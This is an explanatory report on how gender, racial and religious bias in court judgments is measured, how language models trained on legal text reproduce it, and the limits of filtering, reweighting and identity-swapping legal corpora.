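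Matthews and colleagues retrained the embeddings on opinions from successively later starting dates. Even using only opinions from 2000 to 2020, they found that African American and Hispanic surnames were still closer than European surnames to disapproving words and to "denied". As they removed older opinions, the gap shrank slightly on the approval test and barely changed on the outcome test. It may be sensible for a developer to leave out old cases because the law has changed, but doing so won't remove these associations.

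### Crime words in different corpora

Another method compares each word with a single direction in the embedding. Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022), in *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and scaled the result to length 1. A word's cosine similarity with this vector is negative if the word leans male and positive if it leans female. They scored 57 words related to crime and defined a corpus's "CriBias" as the average absolute value of the scores, multiplied by 100.

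Sevim and colleagues found that every crime word they list except "complication" leaned male in Law2Vec, a set of published embeddings trained on 123,066 legal documents from several countries. Its CriBias was 11.2, the highest of all. They then trained their own embeddings on 327,248 documents, mostly the same kinds of legislation, and the crime words leaned male and female about equally. In separate embeddings for each jurisdiction, crime words leaned female in the United Kingdom and Australia, and male in Canada, the European Union and Japan.

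One suggested explanation for Law2Vec's different score is that it includes US Supreme Court decisions, in which most offenders are men. If so, the score reflects who appears in criminal cases. Legislation rarely describes real people, and older statutes often use "he" for anyone, so a tester should not combine scores from statutes and judgments.

CriBias also doesn't show the direction of the skew. Two words that score −0.10 and −0.10 give a CriBias of 10, and so do two words that score −0.10 and 0.10, although only the first pair links crime to men overall. Random errors raise the score too, because they can't cancel out once the signs are removed. This may be why Japan, which had very little text, had one of the three highest scores.

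### Topics in Australian family-court judgments

Embeddings mix everything a corpus contains about women and men. In *Diversity on the bench*, Akand, Fan and colleagues (2025) more narrowly compared how judges wrote about mothers and fathers in the same kind of dispute. They took 2,530 Australian parenting judgments from 2001 to 2021 that discussed a parent's capacity or ability, and kept the passages in the judge's own voice. They separated sentences about the mother from sentences about the father and fitted a structural topic model. The model groups words that tend to occur together into topics, and estimates how each topic's share of the text varies with the parent's gender, the judge's gender and the year.

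The model found 12 topics. A topic on decisions and care for the child took up 16 percentage points more of the text about mothers than of the text about fathers, and one on spending time with the child took up 16 points more of the text about fathers. Child support took up about 9 points more of the text about fathers, and marital property about 9 points more of the text about mothers. The researchers conclude that the language of the judgments is clearly gendered.

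The largest differences are less impressive than they look because the model sorted the text partly by the words "mother" and "father". The most distinctive terms in the care topic include shortened forms of "mother's evidence" and "mother's capacity", and those in the time topic include "father's capacity". The care topic was therefore bound to occur more with mothers and the time topic more with fathers. Removing "mother" and "father" from the text before fitting the model would show how much of the gap remains.

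The topics that don't depend on such words show much smaller gaps. Evidence and cross-examination took up 1.4 points more of the text about mothers, and compliance with court orders 1.1 points more. Akand and colleagues suggest that judges hold mothers to a higher standard. The gaps could also arise because more mothers than fathers have the main care of the children, so more of them face complaints about blocking the other parent's contact. The compliance result (p = 0.099) also barely meets the study's lenient threshold of 0.1. The study tested four factors for each of 12 topics, so about five of the 48 results would reach that threshold by chance. Since 27 did, most of those are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones.

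Some of the more telling evidence comes from reading individual judgments. In UNSW's press release about the study, *AI reveals gender bias in family courts*, co-author Mehera San Roque describes judges who credited a father with his new partner's abilities, accepting that he could provide care "with the assistance of his present wife". The topic model would probably have missed this, because it left out sentences that mention both a man and a woman. These sentences, 29% of the total, include those in which a judge compares the parents directly.

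### Expert annotation

In annotation, people who know the law find biased passages and label them. Wen-Yi, Adamson and colleagues (2024), in *Automate or Assist?*, applied this method to the trials of women whom US courts had sentenced to death. The transcripts mostly record lawyers and witnesses, not judges, but the method works for judgments too. Death-penalty lawyers read some of the material closely and settled on four themes: inappropriate emotions, hypersexualization, betrayal of gender norms (for example, calling the defendant greedy or manipulative) and bad motherhood. Graduate assistants with legal training then spent more than 300 hours labelling eight transcripts of between 1,126 and 3,415 pages each.

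On average, each theme appeared in fewer than 1% of a trial's sentences. Passages this rare would hardly affect an embedding, though a jury may remember them. Many of these passages also depend on tone. For example, the lawyers heard a judgment of the defendant in "she now goes and has another baby" but not in "She has another baby".

Only one assistant labelled each transcript, so the study has no measure of how often two readers would agree. Even with two readers, the percentage of sentences they agreed on would be misleading, because the labels are so rare. Suppose two annotators read 10,000 sentences, each marks 100, and 60 of these are the same. They agree on 99.2% of the sentences, but two people who marked 1% at random would agree on 98.0%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which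 gives (0.992 − 0.980) / (1 − 0.980), or about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Wen-Yi and colleagues instead used a language model to label the transcripts a second time. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on seven of the transcripts and had it label the eighth, repeating this for each transcript. Three lawyers then reviewed about 30 passages per theme where the model's label differed from the assistant's, without knowing which label was whose. They preferred the model's label for 57% of the passages about emotions, 44% of those about gender norms, 12% of those about motherhood and 10% of those about sex. These figures cover only disputed passages, so they don't measure the model's overall accuracy.

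The model was most useful for emotions, where it found passages that the assistants had missed, many of them about a lack of remorse. Even the lawyers struggled to separate fact from stereotype in passages about motherhood, because when a woman is tried for killing her child, the prosecutor has to describe what she did to the child. The lawyers therefore created a separate label for factual descriptions of such crimes, which is good practice for any annotation guide.

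All eight trials ended in a death sentence. The study includes no transcripts from trials of women whom juries spared, or of men charged with similar crimes, so it can show that prosecutors used gendered language but not that this language affected the sentence.

### Testing words against case outcomes

Testers preparing data for legal judgment prediction can check whether words for a group occur more often with one outcome. Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024) did this in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, using 85,274 Swiss cases in German, French and Italian. They started with 70 terms that experts had marked as undesirable for referring to groups of people, then translated them and added related forms.

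The court had dismissed 76.2% of the cases in the training data. If a word has nothing to do with the outcome, about 76.2% of its occurrences should be in dismissed cases. The French word "victime" (victim) occurred 3,928 times, so the expected number was about 2,993. The actual number was 3,132. The binomial test gives the probability of a number at least that high by chance:

p = sum of C(3928, k) × 0.762^k × 0.238^(3928 − k), for k from 3,132 to 3,928

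C(3928, k) is the number of ways to choose k occurrences out of 3,928. The result is about 0.00000008, far below the study's threshold of 0.1.

The difference is small, 79.7% against 76.2%, although the result seems conclusive. The test also assumes that each occurrence is independent, but a judgment that mentions a victim once will often do so again. If each case supplied four occurrences, p would rise to about 0.005. That is still low, but many of the weaker results would no longer be significant after such a correction. Some would also fail a stricter threshold, because testing each word in both directions at 0.1 flags up to a fifth of neutral words.

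The flagged words suggest a cause other than prejudice. The German word for a housewife, "Hausfrau", was associated with approval, while its Italian equivalent, "casalinga", was associated with dismissal. Words for being in danger were associated with approval in French but with dismissal in German and Italian. Prejudice against housewives is unlikely to reverse between languages. Differences between the languages in the kinds of cases or the overall dismissal rate are more likely explanations, and a tester could check them by repeating the test within each language and area of law.

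Wehnert and colleagues conclude that they found language artifacts, not social bias. The flagged words include ordinary legal terms such as "victim" and "berechtigt" (entitled). But when the researchers trained a model on the cases, it counted the French and German words for "victim" toward dismissal. If women appeal as victims more often than men do, this model could put them at a disadvantage even though nobody wrote anything derogatory about them.

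### From wording to decisions

A WEAT score can show that words for one group appear in contexts more similar to those of certain other words, but not that judges would have written differently about a person from another group, let alone decided differently. Suppose judges use the word "violent" in half of all assault cases and never in custody cases, whatever the person's gender. If 60 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are in court for assault and the rest for custody, "violent" will appear in the judgments of 30 men and 5 women. The word will be strongly associated with men, even though judges used it equally often for men and women in the same type of case.

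Comparing similar cases removes some of this ambiguity. Matthews and colleagues repeated their gender tests within seven broad areas of law, including contracts, property and crimes. Men remained much closer to career words and women to family words in all seven, so the mix of these areas can't explain that gap. But the outcome gap disappeared in criminal law.

The best evidence of a link between wording and decisions comes from comparing judges. *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, 2024) measured the "gender slant" of judges on the US circuit courts, the federal appeal courts just below the Supreme Court. Judges have a higher slant if the opinions they wrote link men with careers and women with families more strongly. The corpus consists of all published circuit court opinions from 1890 to 2013, according to *Stereotypes in High Stake Decisions* (Ornaghi, 2019). Female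 and younger judges tended to have a lower slant.

As in the Kenyan study, these courts assign judges to cases almost at random, which makes the judges' decisions comparable. Ash and colleagues found that judges with a higher slant voted more conservatively in cases about gender. These judges were also more likely to overturn lower-court decisions by women than by men, less likely to choose a female colleague to write an opinion, and less likely to cite opinions by women.

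So gendered wording predicts some decisions, which none of the other studies can show. The study does not establish that the wording caused the decisions, since both may come from a judge's attitudes or from another trait the researchers could not adjust for. Assignment is also only partly random, because the judges on a case choose who writes the opinion, and a judge who often writes opinions in family cases may have a higher slant for that reason alone. The measure also needs many opinions per judge to be reliable, so a lawyer could not use it to show that a particular ruling was biased.

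## What language models learn from biased judgments

Language models can copy unequal treatment from judgments because their training rewards predictions that match the data, even when the decisions in it were unlawful.

### How training reproduces outcome rates

At each step of pretraining, the training program calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction of the next word was:

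loss = −log p(actual next word)

If the next word is "refused", the loss is 0.11 when the model gave that word a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gave it 0.1. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Models like BERT fill in blanked-out words instead, but the loss is calculated the same way.

Legal judgment prediction uses a close relative of this formula. If y is 1 when the judge detained the defendant and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of detention, then:

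loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose judges detained 45 of 100 defendants in group A and 55 of 100 in group B, although their files were identical apart from the group. If p is the model's predicted probability of detention, each detention in the data moves p up in proportion to 1 − p, and each release moves it down in proportion to p. If p for group B starts at 50%, the upward total is 55 × 0.50 = 27.5 and the downward total is 45 × 0.50 = 22.5, so p rises. The two totals are equal when p reaches 55% for group B and 45% for group A. The model with the lowest loss therefore reproduces the judges' ten-point gap, whether or not the gap was lawful.

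Learning the gap reduces the loss only slightly, though. Predicting 50% for everyone gives an average loss of 0.693, and predicting the correct rate for each group gives 0.688, an improvement of less than 1%. A model trained on a few hundred cases may miss a gap this small or learn a false one by chance. With 100,000 cases, it will probably learn the real one.

When a model drafts a ruling, it predicts each word from the text before it, including the words it has already written. If a defendant's name makes "substantial" slightly more likely than "low" in a sentence about flight risk, the rest of the draft will tend to be consistent with "substantial". The judge then receives coherent reasons for detention, with no sign that another name could have led to different reasons.

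### Proxies for an unstated group

The model can learn part of the gap even if no file states the defendant's group. Suppose courts detain 55% of defendants in group B and 45% in group A. The groups are the same size, and 80% of group B but 20% of group A live in the north of a city. The detention rate will be 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53% in the north and 47% in the south. A model that receives only the neighbourhood will learn these two rates. Its average prediction will be 51.8% for group B and 48.2% for group A, a gap of 3.6 points, compared with ten in the courts' decisions.

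Each additional proxy, such as a name or a school, can recover more of the original gap. Proxies also affect people outside the disadvantaged group. For example, a defendant from group A who lives in the north gets a predicted detention rate of 53%, although judges detained only 45% of group A.

Pronouns and family terms make gender especially easy to recover. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, includes 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, many with no recorded gender for the applicant. OpenAI's o4-mini inferred gender from the text of the judgments, which reduced the share of cases where it was unknown from 38.6% to 15.1%. A manual check of 50 results found no obvious systematic errors. Deleting the gender field from such a dataset therefore removes little of the information about gender.

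### How a yes/no answer widens a gap

A model that predicts a 45% chance of detention for group A and 55% for group B has copied the judges accurately. But if the software turns each prediction into a recommendation, with 50% as the cutoff, it will recommend detaining nobody in group A and everybody in group B. The demographic parity difference rises from 0.10 to 1.00. With only the neighbourhood as input, the software would recommend detaining everyone in the north, or 80% of group B and 20% of group A, a difference of 0.60.

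The cutoff makes the model more accurate. With it, the model's recommendations match the judges' decisions in 55% of cases, compared with 50.5% if the model chose at random in proportion to its predictions. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore choose the cutoff, even though it widens the gap.

How much the gap widens depends on how many predictions are close to the cutoff. If the rates were 25% and 35%, the software would recommend release for everyone and the gap would disappear. Real files also differ from one another, which spreads the predictions out:

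| | Predictions for group A | Predictions for group B | Detention recommended, A | Detention recommended, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical files | 45% | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| Files with little useful information | 35% to 55% | 45% to 65% | 25% | 75% |
| Files with much useful information | 5% to 85% | 15% to 95% | 44% | 56% |

The last two rows assume that predictions are spread evenly across each range. The average gap in predictions is ten points in every row, but the gap in recommendations falls from 100 points to 50 and then to about 12. Amplification is therefore worst in borderline cases and in models that predict poorly. This is a concern because prediction scores in this field are often modest.

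A language model that always chooses the most likely word works like a cutoff. Choosing words at random in proportion to their probabilities keeps the gap at ten points but brings back random inconsistency. Software that shows the judge a probability avoids both problems, although the judge still has to make a yes/no decision.

### Crime words in legal BERT models

In *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models*, Bozdağ, Sevim and Koç (2024) moved the study of crime words from word embeddings to BERT models, including legal ones. They combined sentence templates with crime words from an FBI database to measure how strongly the models associate crimes with gender.

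Template tests generally give a model a sentence with a blank, such as "the person accused of robbery is a ___", and compare the probabilities of "man" and "woman". Because a model may favour "man" in any sentence, a common version, introduced by Kurita and colleagues in 2019, also blanks out the crime and compares the two results. If the probabilities are 0.60 for "man" and 0.20 for "woman" with "robbery" in the sentence, and 0.50 and 0.25 without it, the word has raised the probability of "man" by a fifth and lowered that of "woman" by a fifth.

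A score like this is hard to interpret by itself. Most people charged with robbery are men, so some association is accurate. The association becomes a problem if it influences a prediction about whether a particular man committed a robbery, and a template can't measure that influence. The score also doesn't show where the association came from. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) found gender bias in BERT and three related models with no special legal training, so a legal model's score means little without the score of the general model it was built on.

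### Gender and country names in case summaries

Deroy and Maity (2023), in *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries*, compared summaries of 100 UK and 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments. Some came from general OpenAI models and others from LegPegasus and LegLED, two summarising models fine-tuned on 2,700 US litigation documents. They also tested versions with further fine-tuning on 693 UK judgments and their summaries. For each set of summaries, they counted words for men and women as a percentage of the same kinds of words in the full judgments. The UK results include:

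| Author of the summaries | Male words | Female words | Female ÷ male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 9.14% | 9.12% | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.15% | 6.32% | 1.23 |
| LegPegasus | 5.22% | 6.58% | 1.26 |
| LegPegasus with UK training | 4.43% | 5.06% | 1.14 |
| LegLED | 5.61% | 6.34% | 1.13 |
| LegLED with UK training | 4.52% | 5.46% | 1.21 |

Deroy and Maity describe the result as a slight bias for female words. Their percentages for the legal models on the Indian cases repeat the UK ones, but the Indian word counts show the same tendency. LegPegasus, for example, has 2.4% of the male words and 3.3% of the female ones.

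These results don't show that the summaries treated women better or worse. Judgments often discuss earlier judges, most of them men, and a short summary may leave those passages out. Counting only the words that refer to the parties would test this. The table also doesn't clearly show that legal training causes the skew, since the general model has about the same skew as LegPegasus. UK training reduced the skew in one legal model and increased it in the other.

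The data on race were too sparse to be useful. The Indian judgments contained 10 of the listed words for white people and none for Black people, while the UK judgments contained 8 for white people and 18 for Black people. Deroy and Maity found no strong evidence of racial bias, but with so few words they could have detected only a very large bias.

LegLED, which was trained on American legal documents, produced "United States" unusually often, even in summaries of UK and Indian cases. It did so less often after the UK training. The model also copied the style of its training documents. One summary presents a discrimination case against the police in Northern Ireland as a press announcement by the chief constable's office. A few thousand legal documents can therefore visibly change a model's output, and a few hundred from another country can weaken that effect.

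### Bail prediction in India

In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) tested whether a bail prediction changes with the religion that a name suggests. They took 10,000 Hindi-language cases from courts in Uttar Pradesh, which had refused bail in 64% of them. The researchers used a program to reduce each case to five keywords and two crime themes, then trained a decision tree on the results. A decision tree is a flowchart of simple questions, not a language model. They then swapped Hindu and Muslim names among the keywords and compared the predicted probabilities of refusal. The average difference was 0.237 overall, 0.48 for theft, 0.38 for dowry cases, 0.071 for murder and 0.054 for drugs.

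These gaps are large partly because the model receives only seven terms per case. A name is therefore a seventh of its information, whereas in a full case file it would be one word among hundreds. The themes are also unreliable. One of the study's examples has the keywords "Mohammad", "cow slaughter" and "animals", but the program gave it the themes of murder and riots.

The direction of the bias is less certain than its size. In 11 murder cases where the model predicted that bail would be refused, Hindu names changed the prediction to bail 69 times and Muslim names 53 times, which Girhepuje and colleagues interpret as an advantage for Hindus. In three dowry cases where it predicted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to refusal 22 times and Muslim names 13 times, which they interpret as a bias against Hindus. But Hindu names changed the prediction more often in both directions, as would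 happen if the researchers had tried more of them, and the paper does not report how many of each they used. The researchers caution that the results do not show bias in the Indian judiciary.

Several of the same researchers later tested language models. In *InSaAF*, Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues (2024) gave two of Meta's models, LLaMA and LLaMA-2, about 74,000 short prompts. Each prompt combined a section of the Indian Penal Code, a person and an action, such as planting a tree, and asked whether the law applied. They varied the person's region, religion, caste or gender, and counted a model as fair on a question only if its answer was the same for every group.

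LLaMA sometimes changed its answer when the identity of the person in a case was changed, for example from Christian to Hindu. LLaMA-2 scored almost perfectly on fairness because it answered "no" to every question, including those that described a crime. Tripathi and colleagues therefore combine fairness and accuracy into a single score, their harmonic mean, which is close to zero if either is.

The fairness part can't be compared across types of identity, because the test includes 32 regional groups but only two genders. Suppose each prompt has a 2% chance of an odd answer that has nothing to do with the group. With two genders, 96% of questions (0.98²) would have no odd answers, but with 32 regional groups, only 52% (0.98³²) would have none. An unbiased model would therefore appear much more biased by region than by gender.

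Newer Indian projects use larger models and different kinds of input. *IBPS* (2025) fine-tunes phi-4, a compact Microsoft model, to produce a bail decision with an explanation. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) audits bail predictions by models that process images as well as text.

### Race and prior cases in one US city

*From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a model trained on court records may depend little on race. The model covers 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city. After each hearing, it predicts which of 20 events will happen at the next one, such as a bond decision, a guilty plea or a jail sentence. Its inputs are the clerk's notes, the charges, bond amounts, prior cases and the defendant's race, gender and age.

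Rosen and Culotta changed one of these details at a time and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. The average change was 0.0032 for the number of prior cases, 0.0017 for age and 0.0009 for race. Removing race, gender and age reduced the model's accuracy score from 0.572 to 0.568, while removing the clerk's notes reduced it to 0.534.

The finding is encouraging but narrow. All three changes are less than a third of a percentage point, so the small figure for race partly reflects how little the model responds to any single detail. An average over many events can also hide a larger effect on one of them. If changing a defendant's race raised the probability of one event by 1.8 points and left the other 19 alone, the average would be 0.0009. The model did predict that Black defendants were more likely to have a public defender appointed and to have a judge find probable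 cause (enough evidence for the case to continue).

The test also kept the charges and prior cases the same, so it would miss any unequal treatment by police or prosecutors that those details already reflect. Any such treatment could also leave good proxies for the demographic details in the remaining data, which could explain why removing those details made so little difference.

Rosen and Culotta did not compare the model's error rates between groups, and they state that their result does not establish equal performance. Even if the race field barely affects its predictions, the model could still wrongly predict jail more often for one group. To check for this, a tester would need to calculate the equalized odds difference for each event.

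The model is intended for monitoring courts, not for making decisions, and its tendency to copy the court's habits is useful for that purpose. In one domestic abuse case, it gave a 99.5% probability to an order keeping the defendant away from the victim, but the court issued none because, according to the clerk's note, it had no information about the victim. An observer could use such mismatches between prediction and outcome to find cases worth checking.

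### Legal text or general pretraining

A biased legal model may have learned its bias from judgments, from general text such as websites and books, or from both. The source affects what a court should pay for, because cleaning a legal corpus won't remove a bias that the model learned from general text.

General pretraining alone can bias a model's legal answers. LLaMA's legal answers varied with a person's identity even before Tripathi and colleagues fine-tuned it on legal data, and Hu and colleagues found bias even on traits that court records seldom mention. Judgments may still have contributed, since general training text can include them.

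Research outside law also suggests that pretraining is a source of bias, though not the only one. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned two base models on two sets of instructions and found that a model's pattern of biases depended more on the base model than on the instructions. The fine-tuning was kept light to save money, which may have made its influence look smaller. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that associations with African American English largely persisted when developers trained models further on human preferences.

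*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked bias in Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. The study distinguishes "deep" bias, which changed little after pretraining, from "shallow" bias, which kept growing. Deep bias was 9.8% after pretraining, 10.8% after the first round of fine-tuning and 12.6% at the end. Shallow bias rose from 8.0% to 25.0% and then 38.9% over the same stages. By this measure, most of the final bias appeared after pretraining, so choosing a base model with little bias would not guarantee that a legal model built from it also has little.

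Settling the question for legal text would require training the same model in several ways, then giving every version the same legal task and the same counterfactual audit. The gaps in this example are invented:

| Further training | What it isolates | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bias from general pretraining | 4.0 points |
| Non-legal text, same amount | Effect of more training of any kind | 4.5 points |
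| Judgments | Total effect of legal text | 7.0 points |
| Judgments with names and pronouns swapped at random | Legal language without its links to groups | 4.5 points |

Here, four points of the seven-point gap were present from the start, and 2.5 came from the way judgments link groups to words and outcomes. The fine-tuning data for the task would need equal outcome rates for both groups, or it would add another gap. The researchers would also have to train each version several times, because chance affects the results. If the gap typically varied by two points between runs, five runs per version would leave a standard error of about 1.3 points on the 2.5-point difference, so the difference would be barely distinguishable from zero. Twenty runs per version would reduce the error to about 0.6 points.

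Researchers have built much of what this comparison needs, but for a different purpose. In *LEGAL-BERT*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020) compared the original BERT with versions trained further on legal text or trained only on legal text, to find out which performed best on legal tasks. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) did the same with ModernBERT, a newer model trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained it further on 8.3 million US court opinions, about 13 billion words, and trained other versions on the opinions alone.

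The opinions added less than 1% to the original amount of training text, but they raised the model's score for sorting Supreme Court cases by subject from 65.3 to 67.5. This shows that the legal text changed the model, but Stammbach and Henderson did not investigate whether it changed the model's bias. They have released their models, so anyone could run a first test. ModernBERT's developers did not disclose its training text, and if that text already included many court opinions, the test would underestimate their effect.

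We found no study that makes the full comparison for bias, but early experiments, at least, are now less expensive. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using small models trained on little text as an inexpensive way to study how pretraining produces bias, and argues that these models acquire bias in much the same way as BERT. A developer fine-tuning a model for a court can make a simpler comparison by running the same counterfactual audit before and after the legal training. The difference in results would show how much bias that training added, but not how much of the original bias came from judgments in the pretraining text.

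## Filtering legal training text and why the methods are immature

A developer who finds unequal outcomes or skewed wording in a legal corpus can delete documents, delete passages, change how much each case counts, add copies with identities swapped, or keep everything and document the problem. To find text to delete, developers usually use a toxicity filter, which scores text for insult or hate, but these filters work poorly on court judgments.

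### Deleting documents or passages

Deleting documents is the simplest option because it needs only a rule, such as a cutoff date. But a date rule may achieve little, since Matthews and colleagues found much the same associations in opinions from 2000 onwards. Deletion also leaves gaps in the model's coverage of the law. Courts in common-law countries follow earlier rulings, and a model trained only on later judgments may be able to name a precedent but not explain its reasoning. Even an overruled case is useful in a research tool, which has to warn lawyers not to rely on it.

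Deleting documents for offensive content can change the outcomes a model learns. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 rulings on sexual harassment, and the claimants won 600. In 400 of the rulings the judge quotes explicit messages, which are strong evidence, and the claimants won 320 of those. If a filter deletes all 400, the remaining 600 rulings include 280 wins, so the success rate falls from 60% to 47%. A model trained on the filtered corpus would tend to underestimate later claimants' chances.

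Deleting only the offensive passage keeps the ruling but may remove the facts it depends on. The model would be trained on a finding that a supervisor's words amounted to harassment, but not on the words themselves. Rewriting the passage politely has a similar problem, because the exact slur may decide whether the conduct was unlawful. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method for cleaning a dataset's text before training, but its experiments use collections of hateful statements, which have no legal meaning to preserve.

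### Reweighting cases

Reweighting keeps every case but makes some count more than others during training. In the bail example from the first section, judges detained 40 of 100 defendants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. If detention did not depend on the group, each group would have 45 of the 90 detentions. A case's weight is the number expected on that assumption divided by the actual number:

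| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 40 | 50 |
| Released | 60 | 50 |
| Weight of each detention | 45/40 = 1.13 | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| Weight of each release | 55/60 = 0.92 | 55/50 = 1.10 |
| Weighted detention rate | 45% | 45% |

The weighted rates are equal but may still be wrong. In one version of that example, ten of group B's detentions had no legal justification, so the correct rate was 40% for both groups. Reweighting would raise group A's rate and lower group B's until they were equal.

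The method also needs a group label for every case, which many judgments don't include, and it removes any part of the gap that reflects lawful factors such as missed court dates. A developer can avoid the second problem by calculating the weights separately for each set of similar cases, but the sets soon become small. If one contains only two releases from group B, a large weight would make the model nearly memorize those two files.

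In pretraining, developers more often reweight whole sources. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including US case law. They weighted each source mainly by how well small models trained on it did on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The mixture includes the case law once, UK parliamentary debates six times and a quarter of the text from the US Government Publishing Office. These weights could change what a model learns about different groups, but the team did not choose them for that reason.

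### Adding copies with identities swapped

In its simplest form, identity swapping adds a gender-reversed copy of each sentence that mentions a man or a woman. When the copies keep the original outcomes, this has the same effect as reweighting. If groups A and B were men and women, each would end up with 90 detentions in 200 files, or 45% again.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* reports a test on about 100 million words of mostly everyday English, such as subtitles and children's books. Adding the swapped sentences enlarged the corpus by about 59% and made the trained model prefer stereotyped sentences less often. Duplicating the same number of random sentences had only a small effect, so most of the improvement came from the swap. Using a language model to rewrite the corpus, with references to race and gender changed at random, reduced bias more than swapping did and slightly improved the trained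 model's language skills.

Swapping names and pronouns is harder in legal text. The word "her" can become "him" or "his" depending on the sentence, and changing the names in a citation can create a citation to a case that does not exist. A swapped equal-pay judgment would record a ruling that no court made, and a swapped pregnancy case would make no sense. Developers therefore need to exclude citations, quoted statutes and any case in which the person's group matters legally from swapping. They should also mark the swapped copies as artificial and keep them out of retrieval databases, where a judge might mistake one for a real precedent. Swapping pronouns also leaves proxies for gender, such as occupation, in place.

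### Keeping everything and documenting it

Documentation lets later users see what a model learned from, though it doesn't reduce the model's bias. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) describes a collection of more than 132 million documents, most of them legal or governmental. The collection includes each document's original file, source, licence and digital fingerprint, and links every processed version back to the original. A tester who finds a suspicious passage in the training text can trace it to the document it came from.

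The project focuses mainly on copyright, and its standard fields don't include the parties' groups or the outcome. Documentation designed to reveal bias would add these where the judgment states them. It would also list each filter with its version and cutoff, and give the number of deleted cases by group, outcome and area of law. With those numbers, a reader could detect the problem in the harassment example without seeing the deleted rulings.

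Developers of general models, by contrast, tend to disclose less about filtering than they used to. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found this trend when they surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets for *What Are They Filtering Out?* In its report on Gemma, for example, Google says little more than that it used heuristics and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

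Documentation can also be wrong. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about two trillion tokens as free of copyright or openly licensed, but Bommarito and colleagues had already reported that even a brief look at it turned up a significant amount of restricted material.

### Toxicity filters and the Pile of Law

In 2022, toxicity filtering of training text was inconsistent. The developers of C4, a large web dataset, used a list of banned words, while GPT-3's developers reported no toxicity filter. Henderson and colleagues used their Pile of Law dataset to test how four filters would treat US Supreme Court opinions.

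Two of their examples come from famous cases about race. *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) held that Black Americans whose ancestors had been slaves could not be citizens. *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) struck down a ban on interracial marriage, and the passage they tested is the court's quotation of that ban, which begins, "if any white person intermarry with a colored person". The table shows how each filter scored the passages and which ones a developer would delete by removing everything above a cutoff.

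| | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loving* | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Deleted above 0.5 | *Loving* | *Loving* | *Loving* | Both |
| Deleted above 0.6 | Neither | Neither | Neither | *Loving* |

Two scores fall exactly on a cutoff, so if the rule were "at or above" instead of "above", Perspective would delete both passages at 0.5 and Detoxify would delete *Loving* at 0.6. No cutoff under either rule would delete only *Dred Scott*, because all four filters gave *Loving* the higher score. A developer who deletes whole documents could therefore lose the ruling that ended the marriage bans and keep the one that denied Black people citizenship.

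The filters differed widely on a third passage, from *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), another civil rights case. The court wrote that "the majority needs no protection against discrimination." Three filters scored this at 0.05 or less, but ToxiGen gave it 0.81, perhaps because the sentence contrasts a majority with a minority.

Three passages chosen as illustrations can't establish an error rate, but Henderson and colleagues found wider signs of the same problem. Agreement between two filters, profanity-check and Perspective, was very low on sentences from the oldest Supreme Court cases and rose over time (measured by Cohen's kappa), which suggests that archaic language was part of the difficulty. The share of sentences in civil rights cases that filters marked as toxic also jumped between 1950 and 1970, when the court was dismantling legal segregation. Many of these opinions probably quoted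 racist laws to strike them down.

The scores also depended heavily on how much text a filter scored at once. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The average score dropped by 55 to 57 percentage points. A drop of 56 points would take a sentence from 0.95 to 0.39, so a filter with a 0.5 cutoff would remove the sentence alone but keep it in context. Some of the drop may be correct, because the neighbouring sentences can show that the judge is quoting someone. But the researchers found clearly abusive passages that scored low. Choosing the highest-scoring sentences probably exaggerates the effect, since their scores could hardly go up.

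A filter that reads one sentence at a time can cause long judgments to be deleted by mistake. If the filter wrongly flags one sentence in 1,000 and the developer deletes any document with a flagged sentence, a judgment of 300 sentences has a 26% chance of deletion (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). If the judgment quotes so much abuse that the filter flags one sentence in 100, the chance rises to 95%.

These filters are several years old, and a current large language model would probably be better at recognising a quotation. But running one over billions of sentences is expensive, so developers still use small classifiers and word lists. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four such filters on sentences from web pages. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included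 many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the share might be lower across all the flagged text.

The same study found that a list of sexual terms used by the developers of C4 was more likely to flag sentences about transgender people. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list accounted for 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. If the same happened with judgments, a model would be trained on fewer cases about transgender people's rights.

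### Effects of removing offensive text

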